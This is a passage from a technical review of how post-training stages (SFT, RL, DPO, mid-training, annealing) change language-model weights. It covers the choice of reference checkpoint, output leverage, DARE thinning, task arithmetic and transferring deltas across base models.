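The scores also show why distance from the base can't measure a stage's contribution. MiMo's RL-Zero stage raised the score by 40 points and SFT raised it by 56, but RL-Zero moved the weights only about 1% as far. The five tests cover only maths, so the SFT stage that slightly lowered Eurus-2's score may have taught the model something they don't measure, such as a format that made the later RL more effective.

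### When the "base" is already post-trained

Of the 12 RL models that Zhu and colleagues list, only three started from a pretrained base. Six started from models distilled from DeepSeek R1, and one from Klear's SFT model. The other two, Polaris-4B-Preview and UloRL-A3B, started from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which are Qwen's post-trained chat models (the pretrained versions have the suffix "-Base"). UloRL-A3B has the highest share of unchanged weights in the table, but that share is measured relative to a model that was already post-trained and may have had less left to learn than a pretrained model would.

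A distilled starting model has already been through several stages of training. Qi and colleagues identify the base of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is more specific than the "Qwen-1.5B" in Zhu and colleagues' table. DeepScaleR lies 0.001 from the distilled model and scores 2.6 points higher. It lies about 0.19 from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and scores 20.5 points higher. Neither comparison isolates everything that RL contributed, because the teacher, DeepSeek R1, was itself trained with RL, and some of the effect reached the student through SFT. The weight change from imitation alone can therefore include an indirect effect of RL.

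The similar names of base and chat models can also lead researchers to subtract the wrong checkpoint, which may have happened with UniReason. Qi and colleagues find that its SFT and RL updates are nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.98 and displacements of 0.084 and 0.0825. They conclude that once data and compute are matched, choosing SFT or RL barely affects where the weights move. But they list the starting model as Qwen3-14B, the chat model, while Zhu and colleagues list Qwen3-14B-Base for the same two UniReason models.

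If Qwen3-14B-Base is correct, both of Qi and colleagues' deltas include the entire difference between Qwen's chat and base models, and this shared part could produce the match. Suppose it has a displacement of 0.0825, RL added almost nothing, and SFT added an update at right angles to it. Then

$$\|S\| \approx \sqrt{0.084^2 - 0.0825^2} \approx 0.016, \qquad \cos \approx \frac{0.0825}{0.084} \approx 0.98.$$

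The cosine is the one they report, and 0.016 is an ordinary displacement for a light SFT stage.

Other measurements also suggest that UniReason's RL started from Qwen3-14B-Base. The four other RL models trained on maths from a base moved by only 0.001 to 0.005, so with the other starting point, UniReason's RL would have moved the weights at least 16 times as far as any of them. Zhu and colleagues also found that 68.3% of the RL model's weights were identical to those of Qwen3-14B-Base, which would be very unlikely if all of Qwen's post-training separated the two models. Recalculating the cosine with Qwen3-14B-Base as the reference would settle the question. Until that is done, the UniReason pair is poor evidence that SFT and RL make the same changes.

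SkyRL-Agent may have the opposite problem. Qi and colleagues measure its displacement from Qwen3-8B-Base as 0.081, almost the same as UniReason's and far above that of the other RL-only models. If its developers started from the chat model Qwen3-8B instead, most of this displacement would come from Qwen's own post-training.

### Matching the reference to the question

The weight change due to RL is the difference between the RL-trained model and the exact checkpoint RL started from, whether its developers call that checkpoint a base, SFT or chat model. Measuring from an earlier checkpoint also includes changes from the training in between, which are usually larger than the RL update. If the developers didn't release the starting checkpoint, the available delta describes the pipeline as a whole, and calling it "the RL update" would be wrong.

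The base is the better reference for measuring how far a finished model has moved from pretraining. It can also reveal gradual drift that is easy to miss when each stage is measured separately. Ten successive RL stages that each moved the model by 0.001 would look negligible from their own starting points, but together they could move it by up to about 0.01. A fixed reference would show how much of this movement had accumulated and how much had cancelled out.

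Comparing SFT with RL as methods requires two runs from the same checkpoint, with data and training length as similar as possible. A pipeline that runs SFT and then RL can't provide this, because RL starts from a model that SFT has already changed. Testing whether RL reverses SFT does require such a pipeline, and a comparison of the base, the SFT model and the RL model. The delta from the SFT model to the RL model gives the direction in which RL moved the weights, and the base is needed to tell whether they moved back towards it.

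## Measuring from before or after annealing

Most base models in these comparisons had already gone through annealing. Measuring from the pre-anneal checkpoint instead adds two changes to the delta. Random fluctuations in the weights shrink as the learning rate falls, and the new data that usually arrives at the same time pushes the weights in a consistent direction.

Soofi S, a German-English model with about 30 billion parameters, shows why the effects of lowering the learning rate and changing the data are hard to separate. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that held the learning rate at 0.001 for 20 trillion tokens and then lowered it to 0.00001 over another 5 trillion. When the rate began to fall, the run also switched to a higher-quality mix with more specialised maths, code, reasoning and instruction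 data. It then continued on that mix for 1.58 trillion more tokens at the low rate. Annealing thus took up about a quarter of all training, compared with just over 1% for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, so a pre-anneal reference adds much more training to the delta for some models than for others.

### Noise at a constant learning rate

Each training step estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, so part of every update is random. At a constant learning rate, this randomness keeps the weights moving around a good solution, and lowering the rate makes the steps smaller so the weights can get closer to it.

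Shiromani describes this with a noisy quadratic model. The loss rises with the square of the distance from a minimum, steeply in some directions and gently in others, and gradient noise is stronger in the steep directions. There the noise pushes the weights away harder, but the slope also pulls them back harder. The two effects balance, so the fluctuations end up equally large in every direction, with a variance of η/(2*B*), where η is the learning rate and *B* the batch size. Two checkpoints *w* steps apart then have an expected squared distance of

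$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta_w\|^2 = \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_k \left(1 - e^{-\eta w \lambda_k}\right),$$

where λₖ is the steepness of direction *k*. In steep directions the weights forget their earlier position within a few steps, while in flat ones they can take a very long time. Once *w* is large enough for all of them, the distance stops growing. Its square is then twice the noise in a single checkpoint, because each of the two has its own.

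The variance is proportional to η, so lowering the learning rate to 1% of its value eventually lowers the variance to 1% as well. At the end of the Soofi S run, Droste and colleagues tried a final decay from 0.00001 to zero over 0.3 trillion tokens, saw no clear improvement on benchmarks and discarded the result. This fits the model, under which the earlier decay had left very little noise to remove.

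Pythia-1.4B gives more direct evidence that the learning rate controls how far the weights move. Shiromani finds a relative displacement of 0.027 over the 1,000 steps after step 100,000, but only 0.012 over the last 1,000 steps of the run, when the learning rate was lower.

Removing noise can lower the loss a lot without moving the weights far. Suppose 1% of the directions are 500 times as steep as the rest, and annealing shrinks the deviations almost to zero in those directions and by 1% in the others. If annealing added no new noise, this would remove about 84% of the loss that the noise causes. But the weights would move by only a tenth of the noise's total length, because most of the noise lies in flat directions that a short annealing run barely affects. A sharp drop in loss during annealing therefore doesn't indicate how much of the weight change is noise removal.

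### Long stretches of pretraining compared with random changes

If noise dominates a long stretch of training, the resulting delta should affect the model's output about as much as a random change of the same size. Shiromani tested this on Olmo 3 7B by subtracting earlier checkpoints from the last general pretraining checkpoint. The table gives each delta's leverage, calculated for a small step along the delta. A leverage of 1 means the step has no more effect than a random step of the same size.

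| Steps covered | Relative displacement | Web text | Chat | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 814 | 0.027 | 15 | 3.9 | 750 | 37 |
| 7,814 | 0.065 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 30,814 | 0.102 | 1.3 | 0.77 | 25 | 3.8 |
| 200,814 | 0.220 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 13 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,814 | 0.918 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

From about 30,000 steps on, the values for prose lie between 0.6 and 1.5. Those for maths and code range from 0.6 to 25, with geometric means of 3.5 for maths and 2.1 for code. The noisy quadratic model predicts a value of 1 on any text, so Shiromani attributes the excess to a steady drift that the model leaves out. In these long windows, though, 1% of the token positions produce 21% to 72% of the measured effect across the four kinds of text, compared with 20% for random directions. A small number of tokens may therefore account for much of the high maths values.

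The model is approximate in other ways too. It predicts that distance grows as the number of steps to the power 0.5, but the measured exponent over windows shorter than 10,000 steps is between 0.35 and 0.42. It also assumes a fixed learning rate and plain gradient descent. Shiromani calculates that with Adam the weights would fluctuate more in flat directions, which would put the long-run value at or below 1. Pythia-1.4B's values of about 0.6 for windows of 16,000 and 43,000 steps are consistent with that calculation.

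Values near chance do not mean that these stretches of training changed the model at random. Olmo 3's maths score more than doubled between the end of general pretraining and the released base, although the delta between those two checkpoints has values of 0.78 to 0.84 on Shiromani's three test texts, slightly below chance.

This happens because the measure describes a small step, while training moved the weights the whole distance. With Pythia-160M, Shiromani followed the straight line from the checkpoint at step 32,000 to the final one. The KL divergence in the output rose to 2.66 nats 30% of the way along, then fell to 0.40 at the far end, where the model works again. A random change of the same length would be very unlikely to produce a working model.

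### How much of the distance is noise

Three distances give a rough estimate for Olmo 3 7B. Let *P* be the weight change over the last 141,814 steps of general pretraining, and *A* the change from the end of those steps to the released base model. If those steps added noise to the weights and annealing removed it, *P* and *A* should partly cancel.

Shiromani reports a displacement of 0.383 for *P* + *A* and 0.371 for *A* alone. Interpolating between his other windows gives about 0.185 for *P*. The formula for the squared norm of a cumulative delta then gives an inner product of about −0.013 between *P* and *A* and a cosine of about −0.18, so the later stages undid some of the recent movement.

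In the noise model, the size of that inner product is roughly the squared length of the noise that annealing removed, or about 9% of the squared length of *A*. The estimate ignores small differences between the norms used to scale the published displacements, and the new data could also have reversed something the model had learned. Either could change the 9% somewhat, but noise removal still seems to explain only a small part of the distance.

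The rate of movement supports the same conclusion. Mid-training and the long-context extension used 150 billion tokens and moved the weights by 0.371, while the last 30,814 steps of general pretraining used about 129 billion tokens and moved them by only 0.102. A directed change from the new data could explain the difference, but a higher learning rate during mid-training could also explain it and would have added noise.

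Checkpoint averaging could isolate the noise more cleanly, because it needs neither new data nor a lower learning rate. If *k* checkpoints from a constant-rate run have independent noise of total variance *V*, the noise in their average has variance *V*/*k*. The squared distance from the last checkpoint to the average is then

$$V\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right).$$

Averaging ten checkpoints removes 90% of the noise variance. Subtracting the last checkpoint from this average gives a delta that is mostly noise removal, and its cosine with the real annealing delta would show how much the two have in common.

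The comparison is complicated because the average lags behind the last checkpoint if the weights are drifting steadily, and because checkpoints taken close together share much of their noise. The 32B Olmo 3 base, for instance, is an average of three checkpoints, but averaging would have removed two thirds of the noise variance only if their noise were independent.

### Mid-training and RL in PRISM

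The most detailed comparison of mid-training with RL comes from Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*. They trained seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters: Granite-3.3, two Granite-4 Micro models, Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B, Mistral Small and Nemotron-H. They mid-trained each one on about 27 billion tokens of educational web pages, maths, code, science reasoning and chat data, then trained most of them with GRPO on maths, code and science problems.

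All seven started from released base models, so this mid-training came after any annealing by the original developers. The learning rate rose again to 0.00005, then fell to a tenth of that. The stage is therefore a good example of how specialised data changes a finished base model, but it doesn't measure the removal of noise from a run at a constant learning rate.

Runwal and colleagues compared weights for two of the models. Nemotron-H is a hybrid that replaces most attention layers with Mamba layers, which carry information forward through a text in a fixed-size memory.

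| Model | Stage | Relative displacement | Weights within 1% of old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B | Base to mid-trained | 0.175 | 9.3% |
| Granite-3.3 8B | Mid-trained to RL | 0.0003 | 95.9% |
| Granite-3.3 8B | Base to RL, no mid-training | 0.0004 | 96.0% |
| Nemotron-H 8B | Base to mid-trained | 0.112 | 2.7% |
| Nemotron-H 8B | Mid-trained to RL | 0.0003 | 93.5% |
| Nemotron-H 8B | Base to RL, no mid-training | 0.0002 | 94.2% |

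They conclude that mid-training changes more than 90% of the weights and RL about 5%. They also conclude that mid-training moves the weights 580 times as far as RL does in Granite and 370 times as far in Nemotron-H. Since they give RL's displacement to only one significant digit, the true ratio could be from 500 to 700 for Granite and from 320 to 450 for Nemotron-H.

#### The threshold

The 5% figure depends on a 1% threshold, which misses every change from one bf16 value to the next. Runwal and colleagues repeated the count for Granite with other thresholds.

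| Threshold | Unchanged by mid-training | Unchanged by RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 82.3% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 20.1% | 99.5% |

At a threshold of 0.1%, RL changed 17.7% of the weights, which is in line with other released RL models. The threshold matters much less for mid-training, which changed four fifths of the weights by more than 10% of their size.

At 1%, this table gives 3.5% of weights as unchanged by mid-training, while the main results give 9.3%. The larger figure probably covers only the attention matrices, because Runwal and colleagues state elsewhere that 90.7% of the attention weights changed, so 3.5% is more plausible for the whole model.

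#### Learning rate and duration

Mid-training used a peak learning rate 100 times as high as RL did (0.00005 against 0.0000005) and ran for 25 times as many steps (25,000 against 1,000). If the steps in both stages had random signs, distance would grow in proportion to the learning rate and to the square root of the number of steps. Mid-training would then have moved the weights

$$100 \times \sqrt{25} = 500$$

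times as far, which is within the reported range of 370 to 580. Neither stage is a pure random walk, but a ratio of this size is what the settings alone would lead one to expect. It isn't evidence that the two kinds of training work differently.

The same applies to the finding that RL makes most of its weight changes early. In Nemotron-H, the attention weights had moved 80% of their final distance by step 400. The learning rate fell linearly over 1,000 steps, so the first 400 steps would cover 64% of the distance if every step pointed the same way and 89% if the directions were random.

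#### The direction of mid-training

The size of the mid-training delta hardly depended on the data mix. For Granite, the displacement was 0.177 with maths and code, and 0.175 when science was added. The cosine between the two deltas was 0.52 in Granite and 0.62 in Nemotron-H. Runwal and colleagues take these cosines to mean that the two mixes moved the weights in substantially different directions.

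The agreement is at least as striking, because two unrelated directions would have a cosine very close to zero. When two deltas are equally long and each consists of a shared part and an unrelated part, the cosine equals the shared part's fraction of the squared length. About half of the squared length of Granite's mid-training delta was therefore common to both mixes. The rest comes from the difference in data and from noise, so noise accounts for at most 48% of the squared length in Granite and 38% in Nemotron-H, unless the paired runs shared some of their noise.

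Some of the shared part comes from weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each optimizer step, rather than from what the model learned. With these settings, weight decay would shrink the weights by about 7% over mid-training if no gradient opposed it, and this shrinkage would account for roughly 14% of Granite's squared distance. A delta measured from a pre-anneal reference includes this change as well.

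Runwal and colleagues also tested models along the straight line from the Granite base to the mid-trained model. The share of maths problems solved rose steadily from 17% to 76%, and then to 80% along the line from the mid-trained model to the RL model. If the base and the mid-trained model had differed mainly by noise, a model between them would have averaged some of it out and done at least as well as either one. The steady rise suggests that the direction of the change matters.

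A merge done for a different purpose gave a consistent result. Mid-training on short texts had cut Granite's score for finding information in very long texts from 59.1 to 6.5. Mixing 15% of the base weights back in, which undoes part of the delta, raised that score to 11.3 but also reversed some of the gain in maths, lowering the average from 45.0 to 42.1.

#### RL with and without mid-training

Whether RL started from the base or the mid-trained model, it moved the weights about the same distance and changed similar shares of each type of matrix. In Granite, for instance, it changed 7.5% of the attention value weights starting from the base and 5.7% starting from the mid-trained model. Runwal and colleagues conclude from this that RL applies "identical weight changes regardless of starting point".

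Their measurements support only the weaker claim that the changes are similar in amount. They don't show that the two runs changed the same weights or moved them in the same direction. As with MiMo, the cosine between the two RL deltas would test that.

Despite the similar distances, RL from the Granite base ended about 37 points lower in maths, 14 in code and 5 in science than RL from the mid-trained model.

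### What each reference counts as post-training

A delta measured from the pre-anneal checkpoint combines the removal of noise, the directed effect of the annealing data, weight decay, and post-training. It also depends on the exact step at which the developers saved the checkpoint. Olmo 3 moved by 0.027 over its last 814 steps of general pretraining, about 27 times as far as in a typical RL stage. Choosing a slightly earlier checkpoint would therefore change the delta by more than all of RL did. Shiromani calculates that rounding to bf16 accounts for at most 0.8% of the squared length of this movement.

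Measuring from the annealed base avoids these problems but leaves out any training on instructions and reasoning that happened before it. For example, two developers could use the same million example answers, with one including them in mid-training before a short SFT stage and the other saving them all for SFT. Their final models might behave alike, but the first would seem to have changed much less in post-training. This is realistic, since the mixes for Olmo 3, Soofi S and PRISM all contain instruction or chat data.

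A delta measured from the SFT checkpoint excludes the changes made during both annealing and SFT, so its size no longer depends on whether the developer put the example answers in one stage or the other. That choice can still affect what RL can achieve.

The choice of reference checkpoint also affects how much benchmark gain is attributed to each stage. Covenant-72B scored 62.5 on MMLU before annealing and 67.1 after it. A later chat model's measured gain includes those 4.6 points if the reference is the pre-anneal checkpoint, but not if it is the released base.

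The effect is larger in PRISM. The scores below are averages over maths, code and science, for the best combination of mid-training and RL data in each family.

| Model | Base | Mid-trained | After RL | Gain from base | Gain from mid-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B | 11.2 | 29.5 | 41.8 | 30.6 | 12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.2 | 25.1 | 35.1 | 25.9 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 | 21.1 | 29.7 | 22.2 | 8.6 |

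Either gain is correct for its own reference, but the gain in a single stage can depend on an earlier stage. Mid-training with science data raised Llama's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, only from 20.2 to 21.0. RL on maths and code then raised it to 34.0. After mid-training without science data, the same RL mix raised the score only from 19.5 to 23.1. Most of the improvement appeared during RL but depended on the mid-training data. Subtracting scores or weights stage by stage can't assign a joint effect like this to either stage.

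### Designs that could separate the parts

The cleanest experiment would start four runs from one checkpoint of a constant-rate run, with the same number of steps in each.

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate | Ordinary further pretraining | Effect of the new data, with noise |
| Falling learning rate | Removal of noise | Full annealing |

Comparing the rows would show how the falling learning rate changes the weights, and comparing the columns would show how the data changes them. Giving all four models the same SFT and RL would show whether either change affects the later deltas. Because a lower learning rate also reduces how much the model learns from each example, the two effects may not be additive.

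Public checkpoints already allow part of this, because Ai2's three annealing runs for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model share a released starting checkpoint and differ only in data order. If each delta consists of a shared part and a part that depends on the order, the inner product of any two estimates the squared length of the shared part:

$$\Delta_1 \cdot \Delta_2 \approx \|\text{shared part}\|^2.$$

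The part of each delta that the three runs don't share is noise from that run's data order. The shared part still combines the effect of the new data with the removal of noise from the common starting checkpoint, because all three runs remove much the same noise. An earlier pretraining checkpoint would help separate these two effects, using the same three-distance calculation as for Olmo 3.

Another useful design is to start post-training from several points in one pretraining run. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with small models that learn chess from human games, then get SFT on written-out lines of play and RL on puzzles. It also uses checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model taken after 10 to 200 billion tokens of maths text. In both settings, checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster during RL and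 scored higher after it.

Their scaling results concern performance, but the same design would suit weight measurements. If each branch goes through annealing before SFT, it provides a pre-anneal checkpoint, an annealed base and an SFT model under one recipe. One could then check whether training the starting point for longer makes the SFT or RL deltas smaller, or only improves scores.

Runwal and colleagues ran a related test with Granite-4 Micro, a 3-billion-parameter model. They applied the same mid-training at two points during pretraining and once after the long-context extension. The MATH-500 scores were 65.9, 61.7 and 77.4. They caution that the last checkpoint may simply have been stronger to begin with. They do not report how much the weights changed in these runs, so the test does not show whether the same data moves an earlier checkpoint further.

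None of the weight studies discussed so far measures the same post-trained model from a pre-anneal checkpoint, the annealed base and the SFT model. Shiromani measures each Olmo 3 stage only from the checkpoint before it. Qi and colleagues use the base and the SFT model but nothing earlier, and Runwal and colleagues start from released base models.

The comparison needs no new training, because Ai2 has published the necessary checkpoints for Olmo 3 7B. The most informative missing measurement is the cosine between two weight changes: the one from the end of general pretraining to the base, and the one from the base to the SFT model. Since the two stages used some of the same kinds of data, a clearly positive cosine would suggest that SFT continued a change that began before the base checkpoint.

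## What the weight differences do: output effects, task vectors and merging

RL-Zero moved MiMo's weights by 0.2% of their norm but raised its maths score by 40 points, so a small delta can have a large effect. Sparsity, distance and rank describe only the weights. Researchers can find out what a delta does by measuring how much it changes the model's output, or by adding it to a model and testing the result.

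### How leverage is calculated

Shiromani calculates leverage in four steps:

1. Take a small step αΔ away from the reference checkpoint. At each position *t* of a fixed text, find how fast the logits change. These are the raw scores that the model turns into next-token probabilities. Call this rate of change *J*ₜΔ.
2. Convert it into a change in probabilities, measured by KL divergence.
3. Average over all positions and divide by the squared relative displacement.
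4. Do the same for random deltas at the same reference, and divide the first result by the second.

For a small step, the KL divergence at one position is

$$\mathrm{KL}_t \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(J_t\Delta),$$

where *pₜ* contains the reference model's next-token probabilities. There is no first-order term because the divergence is zero at the reference and can't fall below that. The formula contains a variance because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were. The last two steps give

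$$c(\Delta) = \frac{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_t\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(J_t\Delta)}{(\|\Delta\|/\|\theta_{\text{ref}}\|)^2}, \qquad \text{leverage} = \frac{c(\Delta)}{c(\text{random})}.$$

Suppose a model has 100 weights, and changing one of them affects the output 100 times as much as changing any of the others by the same amount. The average effect is then 1.99 times that of an ordinary weight, so a delta that changes only the sensitive weight has a leverage of about 50, and one that changes only an ordinary weight has a leverage of about 0.5.

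The effect on the output grows with the square of the delta's length, so a delta with a leverage of 900 changes the output as much as a random delta 30 times as long.

### Leverage by training stage

| Stage | Relative displacement | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, two pretraining windows ending at the base | 0.37, 0.38 | 0.78, 0.95 |
| Olmo 3, SFT (Think and Instruct) | 0.15, 0.16 | 5.4, 5.7 |
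| Olmo 3, RL-Zero (five models) | 0.0006 to 0.0015 | 388 to 1,508 |
| RLVR after DPO (four models) | 0.0005 to 0.0011 | 410 to 665 |
| Zephyr 7B, DPO | 0.0014 | 378 |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO | 0.0009 | 1,452 |
| Olmo 3, DPO (Think and Instruct) | 0.0004, 0.0009 | 3,304, 6,165 |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 0.0008 | 22,570 |

These values come from a mix of web, chat, maths and code text, and can be very different on other text. For example, the RL-Zero model trained on maths has a leverage of 4,356 on worked maths problems and 235 on Wikipedia articles.

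An update with high leverage can still have a small total effect. SFT and RL-Zero both started from the Olmo 3 base, so their total effects can be compared by multiplying leverage by squared displacement. This gives 0.12 for the Think SFT stage and 0.0011 for RL-Zero on maths. SFT changed the output roughly 110 to 200 times as much as RL-Zero did across the five RL-Zero models, although its squared displacement was 10,000 to 55,000 times as large. The comparison is approximate because SFT moved the weights by much more than a small step.

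Sparsity is even less informative about a delta's effect. Shiromani kept the size and position of every change in a delta but gave each one a random sign. For the OLMo 2 DPO delta, this left sparsity unchanged but reduced the leverage from 1,452 to about 1.4, so nearly all of the effect had depended on how the changes combined.

A threshold that ignores changes of a single bf16 gap, the smallest that can be stored, can miss most of a delta's effect on the output. Based on the published leverage and displacement, removing these changes from the Tülu 3 RLVR delta removes about 87% of its effect, and removing them from three DPO deltas removes between 45% and 76%.

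### How distance, recipe and reference affect leverage

Much of the leverage gap in the table between SFT and the RL and DPO stages comes from how far each stage moved the weights, rather than from RL and DPO finding more effective directions. Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with fp32 master weights and measured leverage during training. In the SFT run with the lowest learning rate, leverage fell from 267 at a displacement of 0.00024 to 35 at 0.0013. The total effect on the output still grew about fourfold, but it would have grown 29-fold at constant leverage.

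Leverage fell in the DPO runs too, though more slowly. At a displacement of 0.001, it was two to four times as high for DPO as for SFT. It stayed between 200 and 320 in short GRPO runs.

Shiromani also trained Qwen2.5-7B with SFT. At equal displacement, the released 7B and 8B RL deltas had only 1.2 to 4.5 times as much leverage as this run, compared with about 70 to 280 times for RL-Zero against Olmo 3's released SFT stages. The models differ, so this is not a clean comparison of methods. Still, an SFT model whose training stopped after its weights had moved only a very short distance would look much more like an RL model by this measure. The Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 DPO deltas continued to have more leverage, at 3 to 73 times that of the 7B runs.

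Differences in recipe can produce gaps of that kind. The two re-runs of Ai2's DPO stage for OLMo 2 1B had leverages of 1,447 and 1,504, close to the released model's 1,452. A simpler DPO recipe from the same SFT checkpoint reached only 237 to 311 at about the same displacement. Ai2's loss function averages each answer's log-probability over its length, and its recipe uses batches of 128 pairs. Leverage was 5.5 to 7.3 times lower without that loss, about four times lower with batches of 8, and 1.8 times lower with different preference data. A leverage value therefore describes a particular delta and shouldn't be treated as a constant of DPO.

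The reference matters even when the delta stays the same. The 43,000-step Pythia-1.4B delta, which has 3.5 to 5.6 times as much leverage at its end as at its start, gives these values:

| Text | At step 100,000 | At step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked maths problems | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Wikipedia | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Web, chat, maths and code | 0.21 | 1.19 |

At the start, this direction affected the output much less than a random one, although the model then moved in it for 43,000 training steps. These values are estimates from small but finite changes to the weights. The exact calculation gives lower values at the end, from 0.46 to 0.65, but Shiromani reports no exact values for the start, so the true ratio could be different.

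This test covers one stretch of pretraining. The same test hasn't been run on a DPO or RL delta at the base and SFT models, but even a short stage may alter the comparison. Random weight changes had 1.68 times as much effect after OLMo 2's DPO stage as before it, although DPO moved the weights by less than 0.1%.

### Dropping most of a delta

People who store or combine many fine-tuned models often want to discard part of each delta. The DARE method keeps each entry with probability *p* and divides the kept entries by *p*, which leaves the average delta unchanged but adds some random noise.

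For an entry Δᵢ, the thinned value is Δᵢ/*p* with probability *p* and zero otherwise. Its variance is

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,\Delta_i^2.$$

The errors in different entries are independent, so they affect the output like a delta with random signs. Shiromani therefore predicts the damage from the leverage measured against sign-randomised copies of the delta, written ρ_sign:

$$\text{relative damage} \approx \frac{1-p}{p\,\rho_{\text{sign}}}.$$

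Damage here means the KL divergence between the thinned and the full model, divided by the divergence that the full delta itself causes. For the RLVR stage of OLMo 2 1B, ρ_sign is 474. Keeping 1% of the entries gives

$$\frac{0.99}{0.01 \times 474} \approx 0.21.$$

Shiromani measured 22%. At 10% kept, he measured 2.0% against a prediction of 1.9%.

The predicted damage was within a factor of about two of the actual damage for the six released deltas tested, as long as the prediction was below about one half. For OLMo 2's DPO delta, the actual damage was consistently 1.75 times the prediction, close to the 1.68-fold rise in sensitivity from the start to the end of the DPO stage. The formula uses the sensitivity at the reference, but the error occurs at the fine-tuned model.

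If 10% damage is acceptable, the formula requires keeping only about 2% of the entries in OLMo 2's RLVR delta, but about 77% of those in Olmo 3's Think SFT delta, which has a ρ_sign of 3.0. Subtracting the base from a model trained with both SFT and RL gives a delta dominated by SFT, so it would also need most of its entries. The RL part can be compressed heavily only if the SFT checkpoint is the reference.

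### Task vectors

The practice of treating a delta as a reusable object became widely known through Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They defined a task vector as a fine-tuned model's weights minus the pretrained weights. With τ for the task vector and λ for a scale factor chosen on validation data, the edited model is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau.$$

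"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" describes an experiment that used subtraction to reduce an unwanted behaviour. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic comments raised the share of toxic output from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered the share from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Adding a random vector of the same size changed neither toxicity nor perplexity, so the effect depended on the direction of the change, as one would expect from leverage.

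They also added task vectors from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Models made from two image-classification vectors kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models. With all eight vectors, the figure was 91.2%.

The choice of reference affects some of these operations and cancels out of others. Adding scaled task vectors to their shared reference gives

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} + \sum_i \lambda_i(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{ref}}) = \Bigl(1 - \sum_i \lambda_i\Bigr)\theta_{\text{ref}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i.$$

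If the scale factors add up to 1, the reference disappears, so a plain average of two models is the same whatever checkpoint one subtracts. If both factors are 1, the reference has a weight of −1. Suppose two RL models share an SFT stage *S* and then learn *R*₁ and *R*₂. Adding their full deltas from the base gives

$$\theta_{\text{base}} + 2S + R_1 + R_2,$$

which applies SFT twice. With the SFT model as the reference, the result is θ_base + *S* + *R*₁ + *R*₂, which is presumably what was intended.

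Adding task vectors changes the weights by exactly their sum, but their effects on behaviour don't add exactly. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced fine-tuned CLIP models with linear approximations and found that adding task vectors then gave much lower accuracy, so the nonlinear part of the models had contributed to the original success. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that interactions between task vectors can produce behaviour that a linear account doesn't predict. Low leverage or a small angle doesn't guarantee that a combination of task vectors will work.

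### Moving post-training to a newer base

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, tried to avoid having to repeat post-training each time a developer updates a base model. They subtracted the weights of the Llama 3 base model from those of the Llama 3 instruct model and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base model. The table gives some of the scores for the 70-billion-parameter models.

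| Test | Llama 3.1 base | With the Llama 3 delta | Llama 3 instruct | Llama 3.1 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 78.5 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 83.9 | 81.5 | 87.7 |
| HumanEval (code) | 39.0 | 78.7 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.3 | 92.3 | 93.3 | 95.4 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 16.2 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 66.2 |

Over all 12 tests, the combined model reached about 95% of Llama 3.1 instruct's average. The delta clearly works on a base other than the one it came from. But the old Llama 3 instruct model also reaches about 95%, without any transfer. This is the right control, because

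$$\theta'_{\text{base}} + (\theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) = \theta_{\text{post}} + (\theta'_{\text{base}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

Moving the post-training delta to the new base gives the same weights as adding the base upgrade to the old instruct model. The upgrade raised the average from 58.9 to 59.9 at 8 billion parameters but did not change it at 70 billion.

Changing the base helped much more when the new base had learned something specific. Cao and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 3.1 on a document from an unfamiliar domain and then added the existing instruct delta. The resulting 70B model correctly answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the document, while the ordinary instruct model got none right. Most of its general scores changed little, though its score on a tool-use test fell from 75.7 to 71.3. Cao and colleagues list the lack of annealing in the continued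 pretraining as one possible reason for such losses.

They also predicted each combined model's score by adding the old post-training gain to the new base's score. They report that the predictions explain over 99% of the variation in real scores and that real scores were about 98% of the predicted ones. However, some tests fit poorly. For the 70B model on MATH, the prediction is

$$16.2 + (50.0 - 27.5) = 38.7,$$

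but the real score was 49.8. The old instruct model's score of 50.0 would have been a much better prediction.

### Shifting the reference to compress deltas

Many models fine-tuned from one base take less space if the base is stored once, with a compressed delta for each model. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Base Model Shift for Delta Compression*, argue that the pretrained model is rarely the best reference for computing these deltas. They shift the reference towards the average of the fine-tuned models, by a different amount for each task, and compress each model's difference from the shifted reference. This difference is smaller, so dropping most of it should lose less.

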